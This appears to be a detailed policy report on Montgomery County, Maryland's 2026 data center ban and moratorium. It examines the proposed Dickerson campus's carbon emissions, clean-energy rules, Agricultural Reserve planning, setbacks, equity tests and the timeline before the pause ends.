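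The greenhouse gas inventory covers the whole community, including residents, businesses, industry, and the county government, according to The MoCo Show's *Montgomery Community-Wide Greenhouse Gas Emissions Decreased by 30 Percent*. A private campus's emissions would therefore count toward the total.

Because of this method, the county's emissions total depends heavily on things the county doesn't control. A cleaner grid was one of the largest reasons for the drop in emissions between 2005 and 2020, along with more efficient commercial buildings and less driving per person. MoCo360 reported that activists and county officials both said the county couldn't take credit for all of the drop.

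### What the Planning Board assessed

The Planning Board assessed the climate effects of the January draft of ZTA 26-01, which would have allowed data centers in industrial zones. In July, the council adopted a ban under the same number, nearly the opposite of that draft. The board's assessment does not cover the ban.

County law requires a climate assessment for every zoning text amendment (ZTA). For the Montgomery County Planning Board's *Climate Assessment for ZTA 26-01*, planners worked through two checklists. One lists activities that affect emissions or the carbon stored in trees and soil, and the other lists factors that affect how well the community can cope with climate change. The planners rated each item's effect as positive, negative, indeterminate or none, and often noted whether it would be major or minor, but they didn't calculate tons of emissions or stored carbon.

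Of the 38 items on the two lists, the planners rated 18 indeterminate, 11 no impact and nine negative. They rated none positive, though they thought several of the indeterminate ones might turn out slightly positive.

The planners gave their worst ratings to electricity and water. They expected a potentially major negative effect on emissions from electricity use, because data centers run constantly and the draft didn't require renewable energy. They also expected a major negative effect on water quantity, because data centers typically use a lot of water for cooling. Backup generators got a minor negative rating. Many items were rated indeterminate because the effect depended on the site. For example, required landscaping might add trees to a bare industrial lot, but a developer might have to clear a forest to build on another site.

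The planners summarized the effects on community resilience as minor, which doesn't entirely match the major effect on water in their table. They expected the draft to lead to few new data centers because few sites would meet its standards, so the "major" rating mostly describes what one large data center would do.

A bigger problem is that the planners' negative ratings describe data centers as a land use more than the change the January draft would have made. The old rules already let developers apply almost anywhere in the county. The draft would have narrowed that area and added standards, so it could well have lowered emissions compared with the old rules.

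The assessment lists 11 of the Climate Action Plan's 86 actions as relevant:

- two on solar panels for private buildings;
- three on new construction (all-electric buildings, less natural gas, and a net-zero energy code);
- three on transit, walking and cycling, and electric vehicles;
- three on forests, tree canopy, and meadows and wetlands.

The plan rates the three construction actions as having high potential to cut emissions. The board added that listing these actions didn't mean the draft would advance any of them. Some would be very hard to apply to a large data center. One resident told the county that rooftop solar might cover less than 1% of a data center's demand, according to Kogel-Smucker and Hartman-Espada. That estimate is about right. Even if panels covered all 170 acres that Atmosphere's website lists for the site, rather than the 110 in its petition, they would average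 roughly 6 megawatts, about 2% of what the campus would need.

The board recommended that the council set energy standards, including a finding that a data center won't impair county and state climate goals, and make developers offset their electricity use with renewable supply or storage. It also recommended requiring cool roofs, shade and similar steps to reduce heat, and limiting the use of drinking water for cooling.

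For the energy standards, the board suggested a benchmark called Carbon Usage Effectiveness, which is a data center's carbon dioxide emissions divided by the electricity its computers use. A data center that runs on average PJM power and needs an extra 20% for cooling and other equipment would score about 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. One that ran entirely on wind and nuclear power would score close to zero. The ratio is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't limit total emissions, since a campus can double in size and keep the same score.

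No climate assessment of the July ban or the moratorium bill has surfaced, though the staff reports for the July votes may contain one. Council staff assessed Glass's failed task force bill in the Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight's *Bill 4-26* (2026), but they couldn't predict its effect because nobody knew what the task force would recommend. An assessment of the ban would probably have rated its effect on electricity emissions as positive. But the county's method covers only effects at the county level, so the assessment would not have considered where the data centers go instead.

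### How much carbon dioxide would the campus add?

Mike Tidwell, who directs the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, estimated in March 2026 that the campus would cause about 1 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, the amount 200,000 cars emit. He said this would raise the county's emissions by 12.5%, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026).

A campus that draws 300 megawatts every hour of the year uses 300 × 8,760, or about 2.6 million, megawatt-hours. In 2025, PJM's power plants emitted an average of 772.5 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, according to AEP Energy's *Bi-Annual Environmental Disclosure Statement* (2026), which draws on PJM's tracking data. Natural gas produced about 43% of the power, nuclear plants about a third, and coal most of the rest. At that average rate, generating the campus's electricity would emit about 2 billion pounds of carbon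 dioxide a year, which is 921,000 metric tons or 1.02 million short tons.

So Tidwell's figure is right if he meant short tons. He probably did, because a typical American car emits about five short tons a year, which matches his figure of 200,000 cars.

His percentage is a little high, because 1 million tons is 12.5% of 8 million, and the county's total emissions are closer to 9 million metric tons. The table gives the results for several loads. The smallest is a data center exactly at the county's 25-megawatt threshold, and the 180-megawatt row represents a 300-megawatt campus averaging 60% of capacity.

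| Average load | Electricity a year (MWh) | CO2 a year (metric tons) | Share of county's 2023 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 219,000 | 77,000 | 0.9% |
| 180 MW | 1.58 million | 553,000 | 6% |
| 300 MW | 2.63 million | 921,000 | 10% |
| 360 MW | 3.15 million | 1.11 million | 12% |

The lower load is worth considering because data centers rarely run at full capacity and tenants can take years to fill a new one. But even 553,000 tons would cancel more than two years of the county's emissions cuts, at the average pace since 2005. At 921,000 tons, the campus would cancel almost four years of cuts and account for about a third of the emissions allowed under the county's 2027 target.

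These figures use the grid's average emissions rate, which suits an inventory but doesn't measure how much a new customer's demand adds to emissions. Nuclear plants and solar farms already produce about as much as they can, so the extra power usually comes from a plant that burns fuel. PJM's *Emissions* defines marginal emissions as those caused by "producing the last megawatt of energy on the system". Supplying the whole 300 megawatts would emit about 1.05 million metric tons a year if the power came from efficient gas plants, and about 2.6 million if it came from coal plants.

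The true marginal figure changes by the hour. PJM's *2018–2022 CO2, SO2 and NOX Emission Rates* (2023) gives separate rates for busy and quiet periods, and counts only non-holiday weekdays from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. as busy. A data center running constantly would use more than half its power in the quiet periods. For a campus meant to run for decades, emissions also depend on which power plants companies build or keep open because of it. Food & Water Watch's *Data Center Task Force Voted Down at MD, Montgomery County Hearing* (2026) argues that data centers increase demand for new gas plants, and speakers at Elrich's February forum were worried about efforts to keep old coal plants running. If they are right, the average rate understates the campus's emissions.

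The campus's diesel generators would matter much less for the climate than its grid power. Running 300 megawatts of generators at full load for an hour each month would emit roughly 2,500 tons a year, less than 1% of the emissions from the grid power.

### Would the emissions just move?

If Atmosphere dropped the project and its future tenant leased the same amount of space in Loudoun County, 921,000 tons would be added to Loudoun's inventory instead of Montgomery's. Much the same power plants would run, because both counties are on PJM's grid. COG's total for the Washington region would also be the same, because its inventory covers both counties.

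Montgomery County's emissions fell 32% between 2005 and 2023, while the region's fell 20%, according to the Metropolitan Washington Council of Governments' *Greenhouse Gas Inventories*. Data centers in Northern Virginia may explain part of the gap, but the inventories don't explain it, and places in the region also differ in population growth, driving and other factors.

How much of the computing would move elsewhere depends on what limits the growth of data centers. If the limit is sites with heavy power lines, closing off Dickerson removes a scarce one, and some computers might run later or not at all. If the limit is chips or power plants, another data center will use the chips and power that Dickerson doesn't. Developers are clearly short of good sites, which is why they have been looking in Maryland, but they are also short of chips and power. Nobody has published an estimate of how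 much of this project's computing would move. If 80% of it moved elsewhere on the PJM grid, the ban would cut emissions by about 184,000 tons a year, a fifth of what the county's inventory would show.

If the campus moved further away, it would emit much more on a grid that runs mostly on coal and much less on one that runs mostly on hydropower. It could also move a few miles north into Frederick County, which would leave Maryland's total emissions unchanged. The state has its own targets to meet, a 60% cut from 2006 levels by 2031 and net zero by 2045, according to the Maryland Governor's Subcabinet on Climate's *Annual Report* (2025). State legislators ordered a study of how data centers would affect those commitments, due September 1, 2026, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025).

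One good reply from opponents of the campus is that local pollution does depend on location. The people of Dickerson would breathe less diesel exhaust if the generators were somewhere else. At Tidwell's press conference, Angie McCarthy of Nature Forward cited a paper's estimate of about $20 million a year in health costs to Montgomery County from backup diesel generators. She didn't name the paper, and she could have been describing the costs to Montgomery residents from Virginia's existing generators. If so, the estimate would weaken the case for the ban, because some of the campus's exhaust would still drift back if it moved across the river.

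Another answer is that pauses work better when many places adopt them. Taylor and Walton (2026), writing to Elrich for the Climate Coalition Montgomery County, said that Frederick and Prince George's counties had already acted by January 2026 and that Carroll County was considering a pause. Baltimore's council later passed a one-year pause on data centers above 10 megawatts. CCAN Action Fund's *Data Center Moratorium Bill Passes Baltimore City Council* says the pause "gives state and local regulations time to catch up". Each new pause leaves developers with fewer places to build, but most of PJM's territory, which stretches from New Jersey to Illinois, remains open to them.

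The most persuasive climate argument for a moratorium is that it gives the county bargaining power, because a company that can't build until the council writes new rules has a reason to accept demanding ones. MoCo Monitor describes Jawando's proposed moratorium as time to develop enforceable safeguards, including on energy demand. Tidwell said his group was "not opposed to data centers" and wanted a truly sustainable way to build them, even if it took longer and cost more. A moratorium only helps the climate if the council writes demanding rules and they aren't so expensive that the company builds in Virginia instead.

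### A ban or a clean-energy requirement?

The council was considering a version of those rules before July. As of June 12, the amended ZTA 26-01 would have required 100% clean energy for data centers and covered projects that didn't yet have a building permit, according to MoCo Monitor's *ZTA 26-01 Would Limit Data Centers to Industrial Zones* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a statement by Fani-González. County planners thought only one or two sites could accommodate a hyperscale data center under the new standards. The sponsors dropped these provisions when they turned the proposal into a ban.

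Atmosphere hadn't offered anything similar. The Southern Maryland Chronicle reported that the company had talked about possibly using small nuclear reactors later but hadn't committed to 100% clean energy from the start. Atmosphere said at county meetings that it would rely on the PJM grid.

A strict clean-energy requirement could keep total emissions lower than a ban would. A campus running on new clean power that nobody would otherwise have built would add very little carbon dioxide, while the same computers would add about 921,000 tons a year if a ban pushed them onto ordinary grid power in Virginia. A weak requirement would be worse than a ban, because the campus would open and emissions would rise about as much as with no requirement.

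The county's emissions inventory might not show the benefit of even a strict clean-energy requirement. Multiplying all the electricity used in the county by the grid's average emissions rate gives a building no credit for clean power its owner buys elsewhere. Unless COG adjusted for those purchases, a campus with excellent clean-energy contracts would still appear as a 10% increase. A council that cared only about its 2035 number would therefore choose the ban, even if the requirement did more for the climate.

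### What "100% clean" can mean

How much the June proposal would help the county meet its climate goals depends a lot on what counts as clean energy and how a developer would have to match it to the campus's use. MoCo Monitor's summary of the proposal doesn't include either detail.

The easiest standard to meet uses annual certificates. The owner of a wind or solar farm gets one certificate for each megawatt-hour the farm produces and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The operator of a 300-megawatt campus would buy about 2.6 million certificates a year and call the campus 100% renewable. But if the certificates came from a wind farm that had been running profitably for ten years, the farm might have produced the same power without the purchase, and gas and coal plants would still have to produce more to supply the campus.

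Requiring new generation deals with that problem. The Planning Board had recommended something similar when it asked for purchases that "result in new renewable energy capacity". In its January letter to Elrich, the Climate Coalition suggested counting certificates or power contracts only if they came from renewable sources in PJM's territory that were less than two years old. A source's age is easy to check, but it doesn't prove that a data center caused anyone to build it. The wording also doesn't specify whether a data center developer could keep using a source after it turned two or would have to find a newer one.

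Even new generation can produce power at different times from when the campus uses it. Solar farms average about a fifth of their maximum output, so matching the campus's use over a year would take roughly 1,500 megawatts of panels. At noon on a sunny day, those panels could produce five times what the campus needed, and the surplus would let other power plants burn less fuel. The campus would still draw its 300 megawatts from whatever other plants were running at night, when the panels produce nothing.

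Hourly matching requires the developer to match the campus's use with clean power in every hour of the year. Solar panels alone can't do this, because the campus would need about 4,200 megawatt-hours of stored energy, or wind, hydro or nuclear power, to get through a 14-hour winter night. That makes hourly matching more expensive, but the money pays for what a clean grid lacks most. There is a loophole, because the developer could meet the requirement with a contract for the output of an existing nuclear plant, and the plant's former customers would then have to get their power from somewhere else.

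The strictest rule would therefore require both hourly matching and new generation close enough for the grid to deliver its power to Maryland, but it would also be the most likely to drive a developer away.

Elrich's draft policy recommendations of January 2026 were looser. They would have required data centers to meet 80% to 100% of their annual demand with on-site generation or dedicated contracts, matched over the year rather than hour by hour. They included maximizing clean energy but didn't require all of the supply to be clean, so a developer could have built a gas plant. A campus powered entirely by gas would emit at least as much as one running on average grid power. A separate recommendation would have required at least 10% more clean energy than Maryland requires of its electricity suppliers, but it didn't specify whether that meant 10% or 10 percentage points.

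The coalition also wanted each data center to have a plan for net-zero emissions by 2035, the county's own target year, and 50 hours of backup power that didn't depend on diesel or gas. For that backup, a 300-megawatt campus would need an enormous battery of 15,000 megawatt-hours, although the coalition would also have accepted payments for home batteries. Storage on that scale could carry the campus through power failures and let it avoid using grid power during the hours when that power is dirtiest.

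The July measures contain no clean-energy standard for any data center, including those under 25 megawatts, which the ban doesn't cover. A 24-megawatt data center running constantly on average PJM power would cause about 74,000 tons of emissions a year. A dozen of them would cause nearly as much as the Dickerson campus would at 300 megawatts.

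## How do the measures fit the county's plans for farmland and industrial land?

The zoning ban fits the county's farmland plan in that it keeps a very large industrial project out of the middle of the Agricultural Reserve. But the planners who created the reserve left the power plant's land in industrial use, and hardly any other industrial site in the county is big enough for a campus like Atmosphere's.

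### How the Agricultural Reserve works

Montgomery County had 213,000 acres of farmland in 1950 and about 131,500 in 1979. In 1973 the county tried to slow the loss by requiring at least five acres for each new house in rural areas. The rule didn't work because many buyers wanted a country estate of about that size.

The county then tried a stronger measure, the Maryland-National Capital Park and Planning Commission's *Functional Master Plan for the Preservation of Agriculture and Rural Open Space* (1980). It set aside 110,000 acres, about a third of the county, as the Agricultural Reserve. The planners wanted to keep a "critical mass" of farms, enough of them close together to support the businesses that farmers depend on. They cited Dickerson as one warning, because it had lost a large farm supply store, a gas station and a market over 20 years. They feared that farmers who saw such losses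 would decide that farming had no future there, an attitude they called the "Impermanence Syndrome".

The main rule in the reserve allows one house for every 25 acres. That made the land less valuable to developers, so the planners gave owners development rights that they can sell to builders in other parts of the county. An owner gets one right for every five acres, based on the old limit of one house per five acres. The owner of a 600-acre farm, for example, has 120 rights. She can use 24 of them for houses on the farm and sell the other 96 to a builder, who can then put 96 more homes on a suburban site than its ordinary zoning allows. The county records a restriction on the farm so that nobody can build those 96 houses there later.

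The planners also recommended against extending public water and sewer lines into the reserve, because new lines attract subdivisions. Residents there depend on wells because they lack public water, which is one reason they worry about groundwater.

These rules were meant to keep suburbs out of the reserve. They do little to settle whether a data center belongs there, because a data center doesn't need house lots or a public sewer.

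In October 2022 the council adopted a general plan, Thrive Montgomery 2050, which directs most growth toward the county's main transportation corridors and keeps the reserve for farming and other rural uses. A general plan guides later decisions but doesn't rezone land by itself, so the industrial land at Dickerson kept its zoning.

### An industrial site inside the reserve

The power plant was 21 years old when the council approved the 1980 plan. Its land lies inside the reserve's boundary, but the planners recommended that the county "confirm existing commercial and industrial zoning" there. Their figure of 110,000 acres also included villages, existing subdivisions and public land.

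Terra's 758-acre tract has heavy industrial zoning in the middle and agricultural zoning around it, and the land to the north, east and south is all in the Agricultural Reserve zone. The site can accurately be called part of a threatened farming area, based on the reserve's boundary, or industrial land ready for reuse, based on the zoning map.

According to Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner, the company's affiliate, the 1980 plan calls the tract the "PEPCO site" and doesn't recommend or anticipate any change of use. The affiliate concludes that a data center on the industrial part is consistent with the plan. That is a fair reading, but the coal plant was operating at the time, and the planners had little reason to think about what should replace it. They confirmed the zoning, which let the plant keep operating, without choosing the site for a new industry.

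In August 2024 Montgomery Planning recommended approving Terra's data centers, and the Montgomery County Planning Board agreed that the use was consistent with the 1980 plan.

About two weeks after that recommendation, the board considered the same planning staff's advice to deny a solar farm in Dickerson. Montgomery Planning's *Chaberton Solar Sugarloaf Mandatory Referral No. MR2024016* (2024) describes a 52-acre property in the Agricultural Reserve zone, where the panels would have stood mostly on good farm soil. The developer hadn't committed to agrivoltaics (farming the land around and beneath the panels).

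The two recommendations, which favor a data center over solar panels in a farming reserve, are consistent if the reserve's purpose is to keep soil available for farming, since the data centers would stand on land long used for industry. They are harder to reconcile if the purpose is to keep the area rural.

The switchyard, a fenced area of heavy electrical equipment, is the only part of Atmosphere's project that would use agricultural land. The planners' 2024 conditions, as listed by the Montgomery County Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings, would keep new structures on the industrial land but allow "utility connections" in the agricultural zone where the approved plan shows them. Atmosphere argues that the zoning permits utility structures there by right. But a switchyard is much more substantial than a cable, so the hearing examiner might have needed to decide whether it counts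 as a connection.

### What the January draft would have required

ZTA 26-01 was originally meant to decide where in the county data centers should go, before its sponsors turned it into a ban. The Montgomery County Council's January draft allowed them only as a conditional use in the light, moderate and heavy industrial zones. It also excluded data centers from the definition of a cable communications system, which would have closed off the category Terra had used.

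In April the sponsors announced changes. The right-hand column below shows the ones proposed in *ZTA 26-01*, a set of draft amendments by Balcombe, Fani-González and Sayles.

| | January draft | Proposed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Any data center | Those using more than 20 megawatts |
| Extra 500 feet of setback | Beside residential, rural residential and commercial/residential zones | Also beside schools and public parks |
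| Water | Avoid or minimize harm to rivers, streams and wetlands | Also submit a water plan and use no drinking water for cooling |
| Noise | Submit an engineer's study and meet the county noise ordinance | No change |
| Screening | Plant layered trees and shrubs; no chain-link fences | Chain-link allowed where it can't be seen from a public road |
| Generators | Meet federal Tier 4 emission standards | Meet the Tier 4 standards of August 2024, or any stricter ones adopted later |
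| Projects without a building permit | No special rule | Covered |

The generator rule was stricter than federal law. Berbert and colleagues explained that Tier 4 engines emit over 90% less nitrogen oxide and soot than the Tier 1 engines of the 1990s, but that federal law still lets emergency generators meet the older Tier 2 and Tier 3 standards instead. The sponsors fixed the date at August 2024 so that a later federal rollback wouldn't weaken the county's rule.

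The sponsors made the change Atmosphere wanted on fences, using the wording that Wallace and Cirner had suggested. The company didn't get the changes it wanted on security lighting and environmental harm. The ban on cooling with drinking water would not have required the company to change its plans, because it already intended to cool the campus with river water.

MoCo Monitor's *Council Proposes Tougher Energy, Water Rules for Data Centers* (2026) reported that the amendments would cover Dickerson. The clean-energy requirement in a separate draft by Friedson, Balcombe and colleagues, also titled *ZTA 26-01*, called for carbon-free power matched to a data center's use hour by hour from its first day.

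### Would the extra setback have applied at Dickerson?

Under the January draft, the extra 500 feet applied to a property that bordered a residential, rural residential or commercial/residential zone. The zoning ordinance puts the Agricultural Reserve zone in a separate, agricultural group, so a site surrounded by farms apparently wouldn't trigger the rule, even if some of those farms had houses on them.

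Atmosphere's layout doesn't leave room for the extra 500 feet at the front or side. In its petition, it proposes setbacks of 10 feet at the front, 151 feet at the side and 653 feet at the rear. The ordinary minimums are 10, 30 and 52.5 feet, which the extra distance would raise to 510, 530 and 552.5. Wallace told the council in February that the project met the draft's setback standards, but that was true only if the extra 500 feet didn't apply.

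The nearest house is about 2,500 feet away, so the people there would have been far from the site even without the rule. But at other industrial sites, the rule would have protected a neighboring farmhouse less than a neighboring townhouse.

The later amendment about parks might have changed the answer, depending on whether the county treated Terra's whole tract or only the 110 acres that Atmosphere wants to buy as the property. Terra's tract borders the C&O Canal and other National Park Service land, while railroad tracks border Atmosphere's part on that side.

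### How little industrial land there is

The county has 3,211 acres of industrial zoning, about 1% of its area. Berbert and colleagues found that 613 of those acres, or 19%, are at two places, the Dickerson facilities and the Travilah quarry. The other industrial properties are mostly small buildings in old business parks and along main roads. The median property is one acre. Frederick and Prince George's counties, by contrast, have several large industrial campuses.

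A one-acre square is about 209 feet across, so a 500-foot setback is more than twice as wide as the typical industrial property. If a square lot needs 500 feet of setback on every side, the setbacks take up 1,000 feet in each direction. The lot must therefore be larger than 1,000 feet by 1,000 feet, or about 23 acres, to have room for anything else. With the ordinary setbacks added, the minimum is closer to 26 acres.

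A single-story data center of 100,000 square feet, the planners' average, would be about 316 feet on each side if it were square. With a 500-foot setback on every side, it would need a lot of almost 40 acres. On a square lot of 110 acres, the setbacks would still take up 70% of the land.

The planners counted 264 industrial properties that border one of the residential zones on the list, about 30% of the total. Half of those are 1.2 acres or smaller. Few, if any, could fit a data center under the January draft.

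They also pointed out that the draft wouldn't have required any extra distance for a property across a narrow street from houses, because the property doesn't border them. Including properties across streets planned to be less than 80 feet wide would raise the number to 398, or 44%.

The planners offered another option, a flat 500-foot buffer measured from the edge of any residential zone. This would affect 703 of the 896 industrial properties, at least in part, and 1,261 acres. The buffer would reach far more properties than the January draft did, but it would be gentler on some of them. An owner would lose only the land within 500 feet of the residential zone, instead of 500 feet on every side of the lot. Leaving out Dickerson and the quarry, the planners put the affected share of industrial land at 48.5%. (That is right only if none of the 1,261 acres are at those two places.)

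They didn't think every data center needed so much distance. They suggested dividing data centers into three sizes, with smaller setbacks for the smaller buildings. Small ones would be under 20,000 or 25,000 square feet, medium ones up to 150,000 or 200,000, and large ones above that. They also wanted the council to exempt a computer room that a business runs for itself inside a larger building.

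### A countywide rule that is mostly about Dickerson

County planners thought one or two sites could hold a hyperscale data center under the amended rules, according to MoCo Monitor. Dickerson is almost certainly one of them, since it has the land, the power lines and the distance from houses. The quarry is the obvious second candidate by size, although its owner would have to stop quarrying the land.

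Clements put the national average for a data center site at 224 acres, though that probably describes new campuses rather than all data centers. A campus of that size would need more than a third of the combined land at the county's two big industrial sites, and it wouldn't fit on a typical industrial lot.

If only one or two sites qualify, a countywide rule for large data centers is largely a decision about Dickerson. Under the January draft, the main question would have been whether the hearing examiner approved Atmosphere's campus and on what conditions. The July ban prevents that approval, at least for now. Fani-González and colleagues want comprehensive siting rules later, but the county may have very few sites to choose from.

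The ban also keeps large data centers out of residential and mixed-use areas, as the January draft would have. The main difference is that the draft would have left room for the Dickerson campus. It might also have let a developer build at the quarry or on a group of adjoining industrial lots.

### The case for reusing the site

The argument for Dickerson starts with the coal plant's existing power lines and river intake, and with industrial neighbors such as the incinerator and a landfill. Atmosphere says keeping the buildings on the industrial land "protects the agricultural land from non-agricultural uses". Terra would also put the forest on the tract's agricultural land under a conservation easement, a legal restriction that would bind later owners as well.

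Clements argued that buildable land in the rest of the county is so scarce that it would be irresponsible to put data centers where housing, shops or other useful buildings could go. He didn't mention Dickerson, but his argument supports putting a campus there, because the county doesn't want new suburbs in the reserve and the campus wouldn't take land from housing.

The campus also wouldn't bring the kind of growth the 1980 planners feared. It needs no public sewer and, according to Atmosphere, no road improvements. Farmers sell to developers when their land is worth more for houses than for crops, and 250 jobs would hardly raise its value for housing.

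One objection is that a data center wastes scarce industrial land, since 250 jobs on 110 acres is just over two per acre. This objection would be strong in Germantown or Rockville, where repair shops and warehouses need the space, but it is weaker in Dickerson, which is far from most customers and workers.

### The case that it would industrialize the reserve

The campus would take very little farmland, so this case depends on its effects outside the property. Noise, light and construction traffic would extend beyond the industrial zone. The private road to the site starts at Martinsburg Road, which the county classifies as a rustic road. Most importantly, nearby farms and homes draw on the same groundwater.

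Taylor (2026), in *Testimony ZTA 26-01*, accepted allowing data centers only in industrial zones, although her group, the Montgomery Countryside Alliance, exists to defend the reserve. She said a facility's size should decide whether it needed a heavy or a lighter industrial zone. Her objections were mainly about water, electricity and secrecy. She asked for an independent study of costs and benefits and said the area's aquifer "should be entirely off the table" for cooling, a use that the 2024 approval already prohibits at Dickerson.

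Atmosphere cites the site's industrial neighbors to show that its campus would fit in. A resident could reply that this corner of the reserve already has the county's incinerator and composting facility, both on land in the Agricultural Reserve zone, and that the coal plant's closure was a rare chance to have less industry there. A new campus would probably keep the site industrial for decades.

That reply has some force, but it is about what Dickerson should become, which neither the 1980 plan nor the ban settles. The site is still zoned for heavy industry, so an owner could build a different industrial project there, perhaps one with more trucks than a data center. If the council wanted the land to become rural again, it would have to rezone it.

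The Planning Board gave no sign in 2026 that it thought the reserve required a pause. It voted 5–0 on February 12 to send the council its comments on the January draft, and it didn't support a moratorium, according to the board's *Approved Public Meeting Minutes* (2026).

### Who lives near the industrial land?

County law requires a racial equity and social justice statement for a zoning change. The Office of Legislative Oversight's *Racial Equity and Social Justice (RESJ) Impact Statement* (2026) for the January draft made no finding. The office wrote that the council had asked it for a separate report on data centers, which would cover the subject in more detail. No published copy of that report has been found.

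The statement includes maps of the industrial zones where the draft would have allowed data centers. It describes clusters in Clarksburg, Germantown, Montgomery Village, Derwood, North Bethesda, Bethesda and Lyttonsville, a historically Black neighborhood in Silver Spring. The small lots make a hyperscale campus unlikely in most of these places. Smaller data centers are more plausible, and the July ban doesn't cover them.

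The Office of Legislative Oversight also reviewed Glass's task force bill and said it could not determine the bill's likely effect, because nobody knew who would serve on the task force or what they would recommend. It suggested that the bill require racially and economically diverse members and at least one expert on equity.

The January draft had its own equity test. An applicant would have had to show that the location wouldn't disproportionately harm "overburdened" or "underserved" communities, terms that state law defines by census tract:

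- A tract is underserved if at least 25% of residents have low incomes, at least 50% identify as nonwhite, or at least 15% have limited English.
- A tract is overburdened if it scores above the 75th percentile statewide on three or more of a long list of measures, such as diesel pollution, asthma emergencies, and closeness to power plants or landfills.

Berbert and colleagues objected that almost the whole county meets one definition or both. They found only two tracts that meet neither, one north of Damascus and the other in Leisure World, a retirement community. The definitions are therefore little help in choosing a better location. The western part of the reserve around Poolesville, just south of Dickerson, meets both.

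The planners recommended using their department's Community Equity Index instead, to steer data centers away from the most disadvantaged tracts. That would distinguish more clearly between places. But the state's definition of "overburdened" counts power plants, landfills and old industrial sites, which the Dickerson area has. An index based mainly on residents' income, education or language would not count them, and could make Dickerson look like one of the fairest places in the county to build.

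## What has to be settled before the pause ends in early 2028?

A new council and a new county executive have to decide whether to allow large data centers on any of the county's industrial land. They can start from the January draft, which Fani-González and colleagues abandoned in July when they asked for time to write fuller siting rules. By early December 2026, no county working group, hearing or new draft had been made public. The only county research known to be under way is a data center report that the council requested from its Office of Legislative Oversight.

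### Who took office in December

Will Jawando won the November 3 election for county executive, as Bixby (2026) reported in *Who wants what from Will Jawando?*, and took office on December 7. The 11 council members took their oaths the same day. Balcombe, Fani-González, Luedtke, Mink, Sayles and Stewart returned, while Jud Ashman, Marc Elrich, Scott Goldberg, Karla Silvestre and Julie Yang are new, according to MOCO Feed's *Inauguration of the 21st Montgomery County Council* (2026). Glass and Friedson are no longer on the council. On December 8, the council chose Balcombe as president and Luedtke as vice president, according to MOCO Feed's *Statement by Montgomery County Executive Will Jawando* (2026).

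Elrich moved from executive to council member, and Jawando from council member to executive. As executive, Elrich could order a pause but had no vote or veto on zoning changes. He now has one of the 11 votes on them. Jawando has lost his vote, but he runs the Department of Permitting Services (DPS) and can veto bills. So the council could lift the zoning ban without his approval, but to end the moratorium early it would need his agreement or enough votes to override a veto.

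Will Jawando has said more about data centers than most of his colleagues. In June he said he believed Atmosphere had good intentions, "but good intentions are not assurances", according to WTOP's *Montgomery County rolls out a 6-month moratorium on permits for data centers* (2026). In March he said any future data center should run on 100% clean energy, use union labor and receive no tax incentives, according to MoCo Monitor's *Jawando Calls for Two-Year Data Center Moratorium in County* (2026). His campaign also called for community impact assessments before any development goes ahead.

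After the primary, Jawando still planned to seek a two-year moratorium on his first day in office, according to *Jawando Declares Victory in Executive Race in Maryland's Largest County* on his campaign website. The council then passed the 18-month version. Extending it to two years would require another bill and move the end date to the summer of 2028.

Jawando's conditions are terms under which data centers could be built. The six returning council members all voted for the ban, and six votes are enough to change it. Three of the six wrote the January draft, which would have allowed data centers in industrial zones, and one of those three is now council president. A stricter version of that draft therefore looks more likely than a permanent ban. But voting for it would be risky, because 71% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area in a Gallup poll cited by Barnes.

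Jawando may have to deal with smaller data centers first. Elrich's six-month order, which seems to have covered data centers of every size, was due to expire on December 12, five days after Jawando took office. If a company then applies to build a 20-megawatt data center, DPS will have to decide whether to stand by its June position that no zoning category fits.

### Working back from early 2028

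The zoning change that became the moratorium took 189 days from its introduction on January 20 to its adoption on July 28. A zoning change normally takes effect 20 days after adoption. At the same pace, the council would have to introduce permanent rules by early July 2027 to have them in force at the end of January 2028, around the earliest date the moratorium could end.

That leaves about seven months for research. A task force like the one Glass proposed, with 12 months to report, couldn't finish in time even if it first met in January 2027. A data center task force in neighboring Prince George's County worked faster. The county council set it up on April 15, 2025, according to the county's *Executive Order No. 15-2026* (2026), and it delivered its final report that November, according to Azha's *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*. The task force recommended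 community input, agreements that share a project's benefits with its neighbors, and zoning that keeps data centers away from homes and environmentally sensitive areas.

But drafting a law can take months after a study is finished. Eight months after the report, the Prince George's council was still drafting its legislation and adopted a moratorium to give itself time.

Montgomery's council can reuse parts of its abandoned draft, which had rules for setbacks, noise studies, water and generators. It would still have to decide how to treat data centers under 25 megawatts and how to verify claims of clean power. It would also have to decide about Dickerson more or less openly, because the county has few other sites for a very large campus.

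Because the zoning ban would stay in force, though, the council could miss the date without much happening.

### What the governor's order does

On September 23, 2026, Governor Wes Moore signed an executive order that creates a common state review for large data centers. A new task force, drawn from several state agencies, reviews projects that expect a peak demand of 25 megawatts or more. It rates each one "aligned", "conditionally aligned" or "not aligned" with five state priorities. According to Barnes, the priorities include having data centers pay their own way, sharing the economic benefits with Marylanders, and giving communities a voice.

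The review also covers the environment. Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *Governor Moore Issues Executive Order on Data Centers* (2026) describes principles that include limits on water use, greenhouse gas emissions and polluted stormwater. CBS News' *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy* adds that the order creates a data center dashboard. The dashboard could be useful at Dickerson if the state publishes each project's numbers, because Atmosphere's petition to the county never gave the campus's total power.

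The 25-megawatt figure probably originated in the state's Utility RELIEF Act rather than with the county or Moore's order. The act, which Moore signed in May, lowered the state's threshold for a "large load customer" from 100 megawatts to 25, according to Conduit Street's *Pennsylvania data center order puts local approval first* (2026). The council adopted the same number two months later. If it took the figure from the act, that is another reason to read the county's threshold as peak demand rather than a monthly average.

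A rating doesn't appear to authorize or block a project on its own. A governor's executive order can direct state agencies, but it can't change state law or a county's zoning. So an "aligned" rating would not let Atmosphere build at Dickerson while the county's ban is in force. A "not aligned" rating should not, by itself, let the Maryland Department of the Environment refuse a water permit that meets the legal standard. It could still matter where officials have discretion, such as over what conditions to attach, and it would give opponents an official finding to quote at a hearing.

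Local leaders similarly told Barnes that the state's framework would inform their decisions but not replace them. They are legally correct, and the arrangement also suits the county, which could use the state's technical review without giving up control of the land.

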